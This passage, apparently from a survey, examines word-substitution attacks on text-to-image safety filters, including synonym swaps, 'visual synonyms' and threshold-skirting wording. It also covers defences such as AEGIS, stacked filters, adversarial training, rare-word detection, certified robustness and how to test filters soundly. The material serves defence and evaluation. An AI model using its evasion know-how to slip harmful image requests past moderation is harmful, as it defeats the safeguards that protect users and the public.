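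*T2I-RiskyPrompt* concludes the opposite, that harmful content is generally easier to identify in prompts than in pictures. This conclusion probably reflects the filters it tested. Its picture filters were small classifiers that each recognised only some kinds of content, while its keyword list came from the test prompts. For company logos, 73.7% of the prompts produced a logo with or without the picture filter NSFW-I.

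### Near words and distant words

Replacing a word with a near-synonym keeps the picture, but the prompt stays close to the blocked concept, so a filter based on meaning can still recognise it. A word distant enough to get past the filter also changes the picture.

Let f(w) be the filter's similarity between a replacement word w and the blocked concept, and let g(w) be the similarity between the new picture and the original. A successful disguise needs

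f(w) < t and g(w) ≥ τ,

where t is the filter's threshold and τ, as before, is the lowest acceptable picture similarity. Suppose a filter blocks cats and both thresholds are 0.7. With invented numbers, the candidates might look like this:

| Replacement for "cat" | f(w) | g(w) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| feline | 0.92 | 0.90 | blocked |
| kitten | 0.86 | 0.80 | blocked |
| lion | 0.60 | 0.35 | passes, but shows the wrong animal |
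| lamp | 0.10 | 0.00 | passes, but shows no animal |

If f and g rank all words in the same order, a disguise can work only when the filter's threshold t is too high. For example, with t at 0.9, "kitten" would pass and still give roughly the right picture. The developer can block "kitten" by lowering t, but a very low threshold would also block people who want a picture of a lion.

TextFooler and BAE tend to fail for different reasons. A filter based on meaning should often recognise TextFooler's near-synonyms, while most of the words BAE substitutes would change the generated image.

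In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues ran five stronger attacks on seven generators, with GPT-4o-mini checking the prompts and a small classifier checking the pictures. Three attacks got at most 8% of their prompts past both checks, and those prompts nearly always produced a harmful picture. The other two got about half of theirs through but produced a harmful picture for only 2% to 8% of prompts. These results fit the dilemma, but the classifier had already removed the harmful pictures it recognised, so some of the distant rewordings may have kept the harmful content and failed at that check.

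### Where filter and generator disagree

The dilemma depends on the filter and the generator interpreting words similarly, and they may not. For example, "moggy" is a British word for a cat. If the word was rare in the filter's training data, the filter might give it a similarity of only 0.40 to "cat", while a generator that had learned it from picture captions would draw a cat. If the generator hadn't learned the word either, the prompt would pass the filter but produce something else, as often happened with the dialect words in the previous section.

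A filter can reduce this mismatch by using the generator's text encoder, as Latent Guard does with CLIP. A word that the encoder represents wrongly then affects both the filter and the generator. An outsider may not know which encoder a filter uses, and published descriptions can conflict. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* describes NSFW-T as a classifier that uses CLIP's text vectors, while *JailbreakDiffBench* lists what appears to be the same program among classifiers based on BERT.

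Sharing an encoder does not always let a filter catch a reworded prompt, because things with different meanings can look the same. A street covered in flour could look very much like one covered in snow. If a service blocked pictures of snow, a text filter would be unlikely to flag flour, because flour is a food and snow is a kind of weather. Zhang and colleagues observed in their 2024 survey that defences worked less well when a prompt left out the explicit word.

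*AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such phrases visual synonyms. The generator's text encoder places a visual synonym closer to a harmless prompt than to the blocked one, but the picture moves towards the blocked content as the generator removes noise.

### How AEGIS steers the picture

AEGIS defends against visual synonyms from inside the generator. The denoiser computes attention in many parallel units called heads, and each head adds its own vector to the result. For each head, AEGIS compares the vector v that the user's prompt produces with the vector a from an anchor, a fixed prompt that plainly describes the blocked content. If the blocked content were snow, the anchor could be "a photo of a snowy street".

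Huang and colleagues found that the internal vectors for visual synonyms were much like those for harmless prompts in the early denoising steps, but came to resemble the anchor in the middle steps. To find which heads were responsible, they trained a logistic regression to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones using the cosines between v and a. A penalty on large weights set most of the weights to zero, leaving only the most informative heads. About 10% of the heads accounted for nearly 70% of the total importance. Training the regression required only 120 prompts for each blocked concept.

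AEGIS then changes the output of the selected heads at every denoising step:

v_new = v − α × ω × ‖v‖ × â, with ω = min(1, max(0, cos(v, a) / β)).

Here â is the anchor scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the correction. The factor ω is 0 when the head's output doesn't resemble the anchor, and rises with the cosine until it reaches 1 at β.

Suppose α = 1, β = 0.5 and v has length 2. For a harmless prompt with a cosine of 0.05, ω is 0.1 and AEGIS subtracts only 0.2 along the anchor's direction. For a visual synonym with a cosine of 0.6, ω is 1 and AEGIS subtracts 2. The part of v along the anchor was 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so subtracting 2 leaves −0.8. The correction therefore removes the resemblance to the blocked content and also pushes the picture away from it. Like Safe Latent Diffusion, AEGIS changes the picture without returning a verdict.

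Huang and colleagues tested it on two kinds of disallowed content. The table gives the share of visual-synonym prompts whose pictures an automatic detector still flagged:

| Generator | Nudity, no defence | Nudity, AEGIS | Violence, no defence | Violence, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 98% | 3% | 65% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 54% | 2% | 51% | 4% |
| FLUX.1 | 85% | 40% | 58% | 26% |

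The results on the two Stable Diffusion models are very good. The paper also describes the method as effective on FLUX.1, the newest of the three generators, but a 40% failure rate is high for a defence.

A low rate alone is weak evidence that a defence works, because a defence could reach zero by ruining every picture. Steering randomly chosen heads in Stable Diffusion 1.4 left the detector flagging almost nothing, but it raised the FID on ordinary prompts, where lower is better, from about 69 to 260 in one test and 549 in the other. With the selected heads, the FID stayed between 67 and 69. AEGIS also did better than the other defences at preserving harmless pictures that resemble blocked ones, such as someone chopping tomatoes or a shop mannequin. AEGIS increased the time per picture from 3.1 to 4.0 seconds.

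The same experiments suggest that visual synonyms are not always far from the blocked concept in text. Three defences that adjust the prompt's text vectors reduced the rate from 65% to between 5% and 11% for violence, but only from 98% to between 37% and 49% for nudity. Huang and colleagues did not include an ordinary picture checker in the comparison. Visual synonyms should be less of a problem for such a checker because it classifies the generated image, although a checker that blocked snow might also block the street covered in flour.

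### Several filters at once

Combining filters helps when they miss different things. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* includes a test of this on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its risk ratio is the share of prompts for which at least one of two pictures gets past the filters and shows harmful content. On the full set of 6,432 unaltered prompts, the averages were:

| Filter | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 79.0% |
| NSFW-I (picture) | 66.2% |
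| Q16 (picture) | 51.0% |
| NSFW-T (text) | 17.0% |
| Keyword list | 11.9% |
| All four | 8.9% |

If the filters missed prompts independently, the misses would multiply. The keyword list let through 11.9/79.0, or about 15%, of the prompts that succeeded without a filter. The corresponding shares are 22% for NSFW-T, 65% for Q16 and 84% for NSFW-I. Together they would leave

79.0% × 0.15 × 0.22 × 0.65 × 0.84 ≈ 1.4%.

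The actual figure is more than six times as high, so the filters often miss the same prompts. Adding three filters to the keyword list caught only a quarter of the prompts the list had missed.

The researchers tested the benchmark's five attacks, all designed for image generators, on a sample of 700 prompts. The strongest attack on each filter raised the average risk ratio from 2% to 64% for the keyword list, from 19% to 52% for NSFW-T, from 47% to 58% for Q16, from 67% to 79% for NSFW-I, and from 0% to 25% for all four together.

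The keyword list, which had looked best on unaltered prompts, lost by far the most effectiveness. The picture filters lost the least, but they had already let through so much that an attacker had little need to reword anything. The most effective attack against the keyword list raised the ratio for NSFW-T by only four percentage points, to 23%. The researchers' explanation is that the altered prompts no longer contained the listed words but still had harmful meanings that a classifier could detect. Other attacks got past NSFW-T by describing the content indirectly.

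### Moderation in current image products

Commercial services have combined several kinds of filter for years. According to Liu and colleagues, DALL·E 3 used keyword lists, a language model that processed the prompt, and a classifier that checked the picture.

Later systems tie image generation more closely to a language model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as part of GPT-4o itself, which lets the model use its general knowledge when drawing. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 adds a thinking mode that can search the web and reason about a simple prompt before drawing. Such a generator is more likely to interpret an unusual synonym correctly, but so is a moderator built on a similar language model. Attackers may therefore find fewer synonyms that get past the filter and still produce the intended image.

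ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, combines the layers described earlier. Its language model can refuse a request, and a monitor checks both the generator's inputs and the finished picture. OpenAI trained the monitor to reason about a prompt's intent. For edits, the system analyses the uploaded picture together with the instructions.

For biological risks, OpenAI also uses automated systems and people to review conversations afterwards, and it suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse. A word-level attack on the product would therefore have to mislead a language model that reads the full request and then produce a picture that passes a separate check, without a confidence score to guide the word substitutions.

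How much each layer contributes depends on the content. In OpenAI's test of the more capable 2.5 model, the system blocked 89.1% of sexual prompts and drew a harmless picture for another 10.4%. It blocked only 9.2% of political prompts and drew a harmless picture for 90.4%. Less than 1% of the prompts in each category produced a disallowed picture. The highest share in any category was 2.86%, for prompts about wrongdoing.

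Across all categories, that share was 1.64% for ChatGPT Images 2.0, 1.41% for the less capable 2.5 model and, as given earlier, 1.09% for the more capable one. Neither 2.5 model's improvement on 2.0 was statistically significant. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, so the figures might not hold against someone who kept adjusting a prompt after each refusal. Its automatic labels can also be wrong. The company has since published a card for a newer version, ChatGPT Images 2.6, on its *Deployment safety* page.

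## Using word substitution to test and strengthen filters

Word-level attacks are a poor way to disguise a prompt, but developers can use them to test their own filters. If an altered prompt keeps its meaning and gets through, the developer has found a gap and can add the prompt to the filter's training data. Research on text classifiers offers two more defences against substituted words: one looks for rare words, and the other guarantees that the label stays the same for every combination of listed substitutes.

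### Training on altered texts

Adversarial training adds altered texts to a classifier's training data, keeping the labels of the original texts. Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack BERT on the training texts of MR and SNLI. They added the altered texts that had fooled BERT to the training data, retrained it from scratch and attacked the new model.

| Dataset | Accuracy under attack, before | After | Words changed, before | After |
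|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% | 18.7% | 16.7% | 21.0% |
| SNLI | 4.0% | 8.3% | 18.5% | 20.1% |

TextFooler had to change a few more words, but it still succeeded on most texts. Jin and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and don't explain why the gain was so small.

A large part of the reason is probably that a sentence can be reworded in so many ways. If eight words can each be left alone or replaced with one of five substitutes, the sentence has 6⁸ versions, or about 1.7 million. Retraining added at most one of these per sentence to the training data, and TextFooler could then search for others that fooled the new model. Some of the added examples probably also had the wrong label, since human judges sometimes labeled TextFooler's sentences differently from the originals.

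In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added four random rewordings of each text to the training data. This raised accuracy under a genetic attack from 8% to 35% on IMDB and from 41% to 71% on SNLI. They allowed at most eight substitutes per word, so these figures aren't comparable with TextFooler's. A typical IMDB review still had about 10³¹ permitted rewordings, and even training on 64 per review did not make the classifier highly robust. SNLI sentences are much shorter, so a few random rewordings cover more of the possibilities, and the same should be true of short prompts.

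For a prompt filter, someone also has to check the altered texts before training. If BAE changes "a cat asleep on a sofa" to "a lamp asleep on a sofa" and the developer keeps the label "block", the filter would learn to block lamps. Developers still train filters on altered prompts. The dataset in *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web* (2025), for example, includes altered prompts and pictures alongside ordinary ones.

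### Detecting rare substitutes

Synonym-substitution attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, measured this for four attacks. In PWWS attacks on IMDB reviews, the new words were typically about 12 times rarer in the classifier's training data than the words they replaced.

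Their detector reverses the substitution. It replaces each rare word in a text X with the most common word of similar meaning, which gives a new text X′. If y is the label that the classifier gave to X, the detector flags X as altered when

F_y(X) − F_y(X′) > γ,

where F_y is the classifier's confidence in y and γ is a threshold. In one film review, PWWS had changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the classifier labelled the result negative with a confidence of 56.3%. The detector restored both original words, and the classifier became 99.9% confident that the review was positive. Such a large drop in the "negative" score gives the attack away.

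On IMDB, the detector caught 76% to 92% of the altered reviews, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 9% of the unaltered ones. It did worse on SST-2, whose sentences are about as short as many prompts, catching 57% to 75% of the altered sentences and wrongly flagging 11% of the unaltered ones.

Those false alarms would be a serious problem for an image service, where most prompts are harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts contain substituted words, and the detector performs as it did against PWWS on SST-2. It would catch 66 of the 100 but also flag about 1,130 of the other 9,900, so roughly 95% of its flags would be wrong. With a stricter threshold that wrongly flagged 1% to 5% of texts, it caught 32% to 67% of the altered SST-2 sentences.

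A developer could also use word substitution to check each prompt twice, once as written and once with uncommon words replaced by common ones. "A moggy asleep on a sofa" would become "a cat asleep on a sofa", which a filter that blocks cats would recognise. But the substitution might also change "lynx" to "cat", causing the filter to block a picture of a different animal.

Mozes and colleagues did not test TextFooler or BAE. Their detector may work less well against BAE, because a masked language model tends to propose common words. In a preliminary experiment, they limited attacks to substitutes as common as the original words. The attacks became much weaker because they had fewer words to choose from. The researchers left open whether the detector would catch attacks that still succeeded.

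### Guaranteeing the label for every listed substitute

A failed attack doesn't prove that no successful rewording exists. Jia and colleagues trained classifiers for which a program can sometimes prove that no rewording using a fixed list of substitutes will succeed. The substitutes were near neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors.

A toy example is a filter that gives each word a score and blocks a prompt if the scores add up to more than 1. In "a cat on a sofa", "cat" scores 1.5, and its substitutes "kitten" and "feline" score 1.3 and 1.2. "Sofa" scores 0.1, its substitute "couch" scores −0.1, and the other words score 0. The animal word therefore adds between 1.2 and 1.5 and the furniture word between −0.1 and 0.1, so the total lies between 1.1 and 1.6. Even the lowest total exceeds 1. This proves that the filter blocks all six combinations, so there is no need to test each one.

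The real method, interval bound propagation, does this with the vectors inside a neural network. For each entry of a word's vector, the program finds the lowest and highest values among the permitted words, then carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. If a layer multiplies its inputs zⱼ by weights aⱼ and adds b, and each zⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, then

lowest output = b + Σ max(aⱼ, 0) lⱼ + Σ min(aⱼ, 0) uⱼ.

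Swapping l and u gives the highest output. The ranges can be wider than necessary, because the lowest value of one entry may come from "kitten" and the lowest value of another from "feline". The program may therefore fail to certify a text that no substitution could break. To keep the ranges narrow, Jia and colleagues trained the classifier to minimise a weighted sum of its ordinary error and the upper bound on its error under the worst substitution.

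Their best IMDB classifier was provably correct on 74.2% of reviews, no matter which listed substitutes an attacker chose. A normally trained classifier of the same kind got 7.9% right under the genetic attack. The guarantee reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The method also worked on the shorter texts in SNLI, where the best classifier was provably correct on 72.7% of examples and accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 83% to 79%.

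The method's other limits matter more for prompt filters. Its guarantee doesn't cover inserted words or substitutes missing from the list. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges grow exponentially with network depth and were too wide to be useful for BERT, so the method would probably fail on a filter built from a modern language model.

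The substitutes also have to be well chosen. Jia and colleagues considered giving neighbouring words a single shared vector, so that swapping them would have no effect. But because neighbours form chains, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary would have ended up with the same vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". An image filter has a similar problem on a smaller scale. If "lion" is listed as a substitute for "cat", a filter guaranteed to block every version of a cat prompt must also block lion prompts.

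### Testing a prompt filter on synonyms

One of the clearest tests of how filters handle synonyms comes from Latent Guard, the filter that compares a prompt with a list of blocked concepts. Liu and colleagues trained it on 578 harmful concepts, using 32,528 harmful prompts and a harmless version of each. They also used prompts about other concepts as counterexamples.

They also tested prompts in which a program had replaced the concept with text optimised to give the prompt nearly the same vector as before. Accuracy on these prompts was 82.9%, compared with 86.8% on prompts that named the concept and 82.8% on prompts that used a synonym.

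The filter's accuracy fell by 4 percentage points, from 86.8% to 82.8%, but the share of harmful prompts it caught fell by about 8 points. The same harmless prompts made up half of each of the three sets, and the threshold stayed the same, so the filter's decisions on that half could not change. The whole drop therefore came from the harmful prompts. By the same reasoning, the share of harmful prompts that the keyword list caught fell by about 51 points when the prompts used synonyms.

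Synonyms and optimised text also tested different parts of the filter. Removing cross-attention barely changed the AUC on synonyms (0.914 to 0.908) but lowered it on optimised text from 0.908 to 0.818. Combining all altered prompts in one test set would have hidden this difference.

Latent Guard did much worse when other researchers tested it. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that it caught 52% of the harmful prompts in the ViSU dataset and blocked 16% of ordinary photo captions. It caught only 18% of ViSU prompts that a purpose-built attack had altered to get past a keyword list. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 57% on plain harmful prompts and 61% on altered ones.

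Both groups compared Latent Guard with their own filters, but their test prompts also differed from its training data. In the original test, the same kind of language model wrote both the training and test prompts, and every harmful prompt started from a concept on the list. Liu and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each outside dataset, which a live service could not do for prompts it had not yet received.

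### Newer filters

Recent filters usually come with broader tests, which make it hard to isolate the effect of a synonym. The closest successor seems to be *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Stable Diffusion's text encoder adds an end marker to each prompt, and the marker's vector summarises the whole text. SafeGuider gives this vector to a small neural network, which scores how safe the prompt is. The network's training data included 8,585 prompts in a category called vocabulary substitution.

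Attacks in that category succeeded against SafeGuider only 1.34% to 5.48% of the time, including on datasets it had not trained on, and the filter let all harmless test prompts produce a picture. But the category includes euphemisms, indirect descriptions and prompts collected from online communities. Many of these are not rewordings of a known original, so these rates don't measure how much changing one word weakens the filter.

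SafeGuider also uses TextFooler's ranking idea to repair prompts. It deletes each token in turn, measures how the safety score changes, and searches for a set of tokens whose removal makes the prompt safe while keeping much of its meaning. The ranking works well here because the developer has access to the safety score, which an outside attacker lacks.

Maljkovic and colleagues also repair prompts, but they use the filter's gradients to find the responsible words and replace them with antonyms where possible. When there is no suitable antonym, a language model chooses a safe word. Their filter accepted 65% of the prompts repaired this way, compared with 85% when they deleted the words, but the replacements preserved more of the original meaning.

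### What a sound test reports

A filter's verdict is only the first result that a test needs. Suppose a developer tests a filter that blocks cats, using 200 prompts that it blocked. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Result | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Some reworded version passes the filter | 60 |
| It passes, and the picture shows the cat that the original described | 12 |
| Both still hold for at least four of five new seeds | 5 |

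The success rate is 30%, 6% or 2.5%, depending on which row the developer reports. All three figures are useful, but only the 2.5% figure measures how often word substitution dependably disguises a prompt.

People should judge at least a sample of the pictures. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared automatic moderation with human judgments of 1,500 generated pictures. The pictures that the moderation flagged were usually harmful, but it missed many other harmful ones. An automatic judge with this weakness would count some successful attacks as failures. The judge must also be a different model from the filter. If the same picture checker did both jobs, every picture that passed the filter would count as harmless, and no attack would be counted as successful.

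Each prompt needs several new seeds because a single repeat reveals little about it. A prompt that passes 29% of the time, the average for TextFooler, has an 82% chance of passing at least once in five tries (1 − 0.71⁵) but only a 0.2% chance of passing all five (0.29⁵). The test should therefore report the share of seeds that pass. It should also resubmit the original prompts unchanged for comparison, which was not done in the Stable Diffusion experiment.

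The number of queries measures how much effort a success took. Averages should include failed searches, because otherwise an attack that succeeds quickly on easy prompts but fails after thousands of queries on the rest would appear to need few queries.

Finally, the test needs harmless prompts as well, because a filter could stop every attack by blocking every prompt. In Maljkovic and colleagues' comparison, one open-source text classifier caught 99% of the prompts from a purpose-built attack but also blocked 39% of ordinary photo captions. The harmless set should include prompts that are close to what the filter blocks, such as lions and dogs for the cat filter. To compare filters fairly, Yang, Shi and colleagues set each one's threshold so that it catches 95% of harmful prompts, then measure how many harmless prompts it blocks.

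### Why withstanding TextFooler and BAE is weak evidence

TextFooler and BAE try only a small fraction of the possible rewordings, so a classifier's accuracy under attack is an upper limit on its true robustness. In Jia's experiments, the IMDB classifier trained on random rewordings got 35.2% of reviews right under the genetic attack, but interval bounds could guarantee correct classification for only 0.3%, so its true robustness lies somewhere between these figures.

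If the filter returns only "block" or "pass", the attacks may also fail because they have no score to guide them, even though a different search could succeed against the same filter. Developers can solve this by giving the attack their filter's internal scores. They should also include BAE's insertions, which TextAttack leaves out.

Even then, TextFooler can only substitute neighbours from its word vectors, and neither attack is designed to find a visual synonym, such as "flour" for "snow". Attacks built for image generators can use a wider range of wording. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) warns that filters based on a similarity threshold are especially vulnerable, because an attacker can look for wording that scores just below the threshold.

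A stronger test assumes that the attacker knows the filter. Maljkovic and colleagues gave an attacker full access to theirs, which learns what harmless prompts look like and blocks anything too far from them. As they increased the weight the attack gave to passing the filter, relative to keeping the original meaning, the share of altered prompts that the filter caught fell from 99% to 12%. At the highest weights, however, the prompts had lost most or all of their harmful meaning, so letting them through was often correct.

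The intermediate settings matter more. At a weight of 0.3, the filter missed 20% of the altered prompts, and at 0.5 it missed 65%. The paper illustrates the loss of meaning with example prompts and pictures, but it doesn't count how many of the missed prompts still produced harmful pictures. The filter's real failure rate under this attack is therefore unknown.
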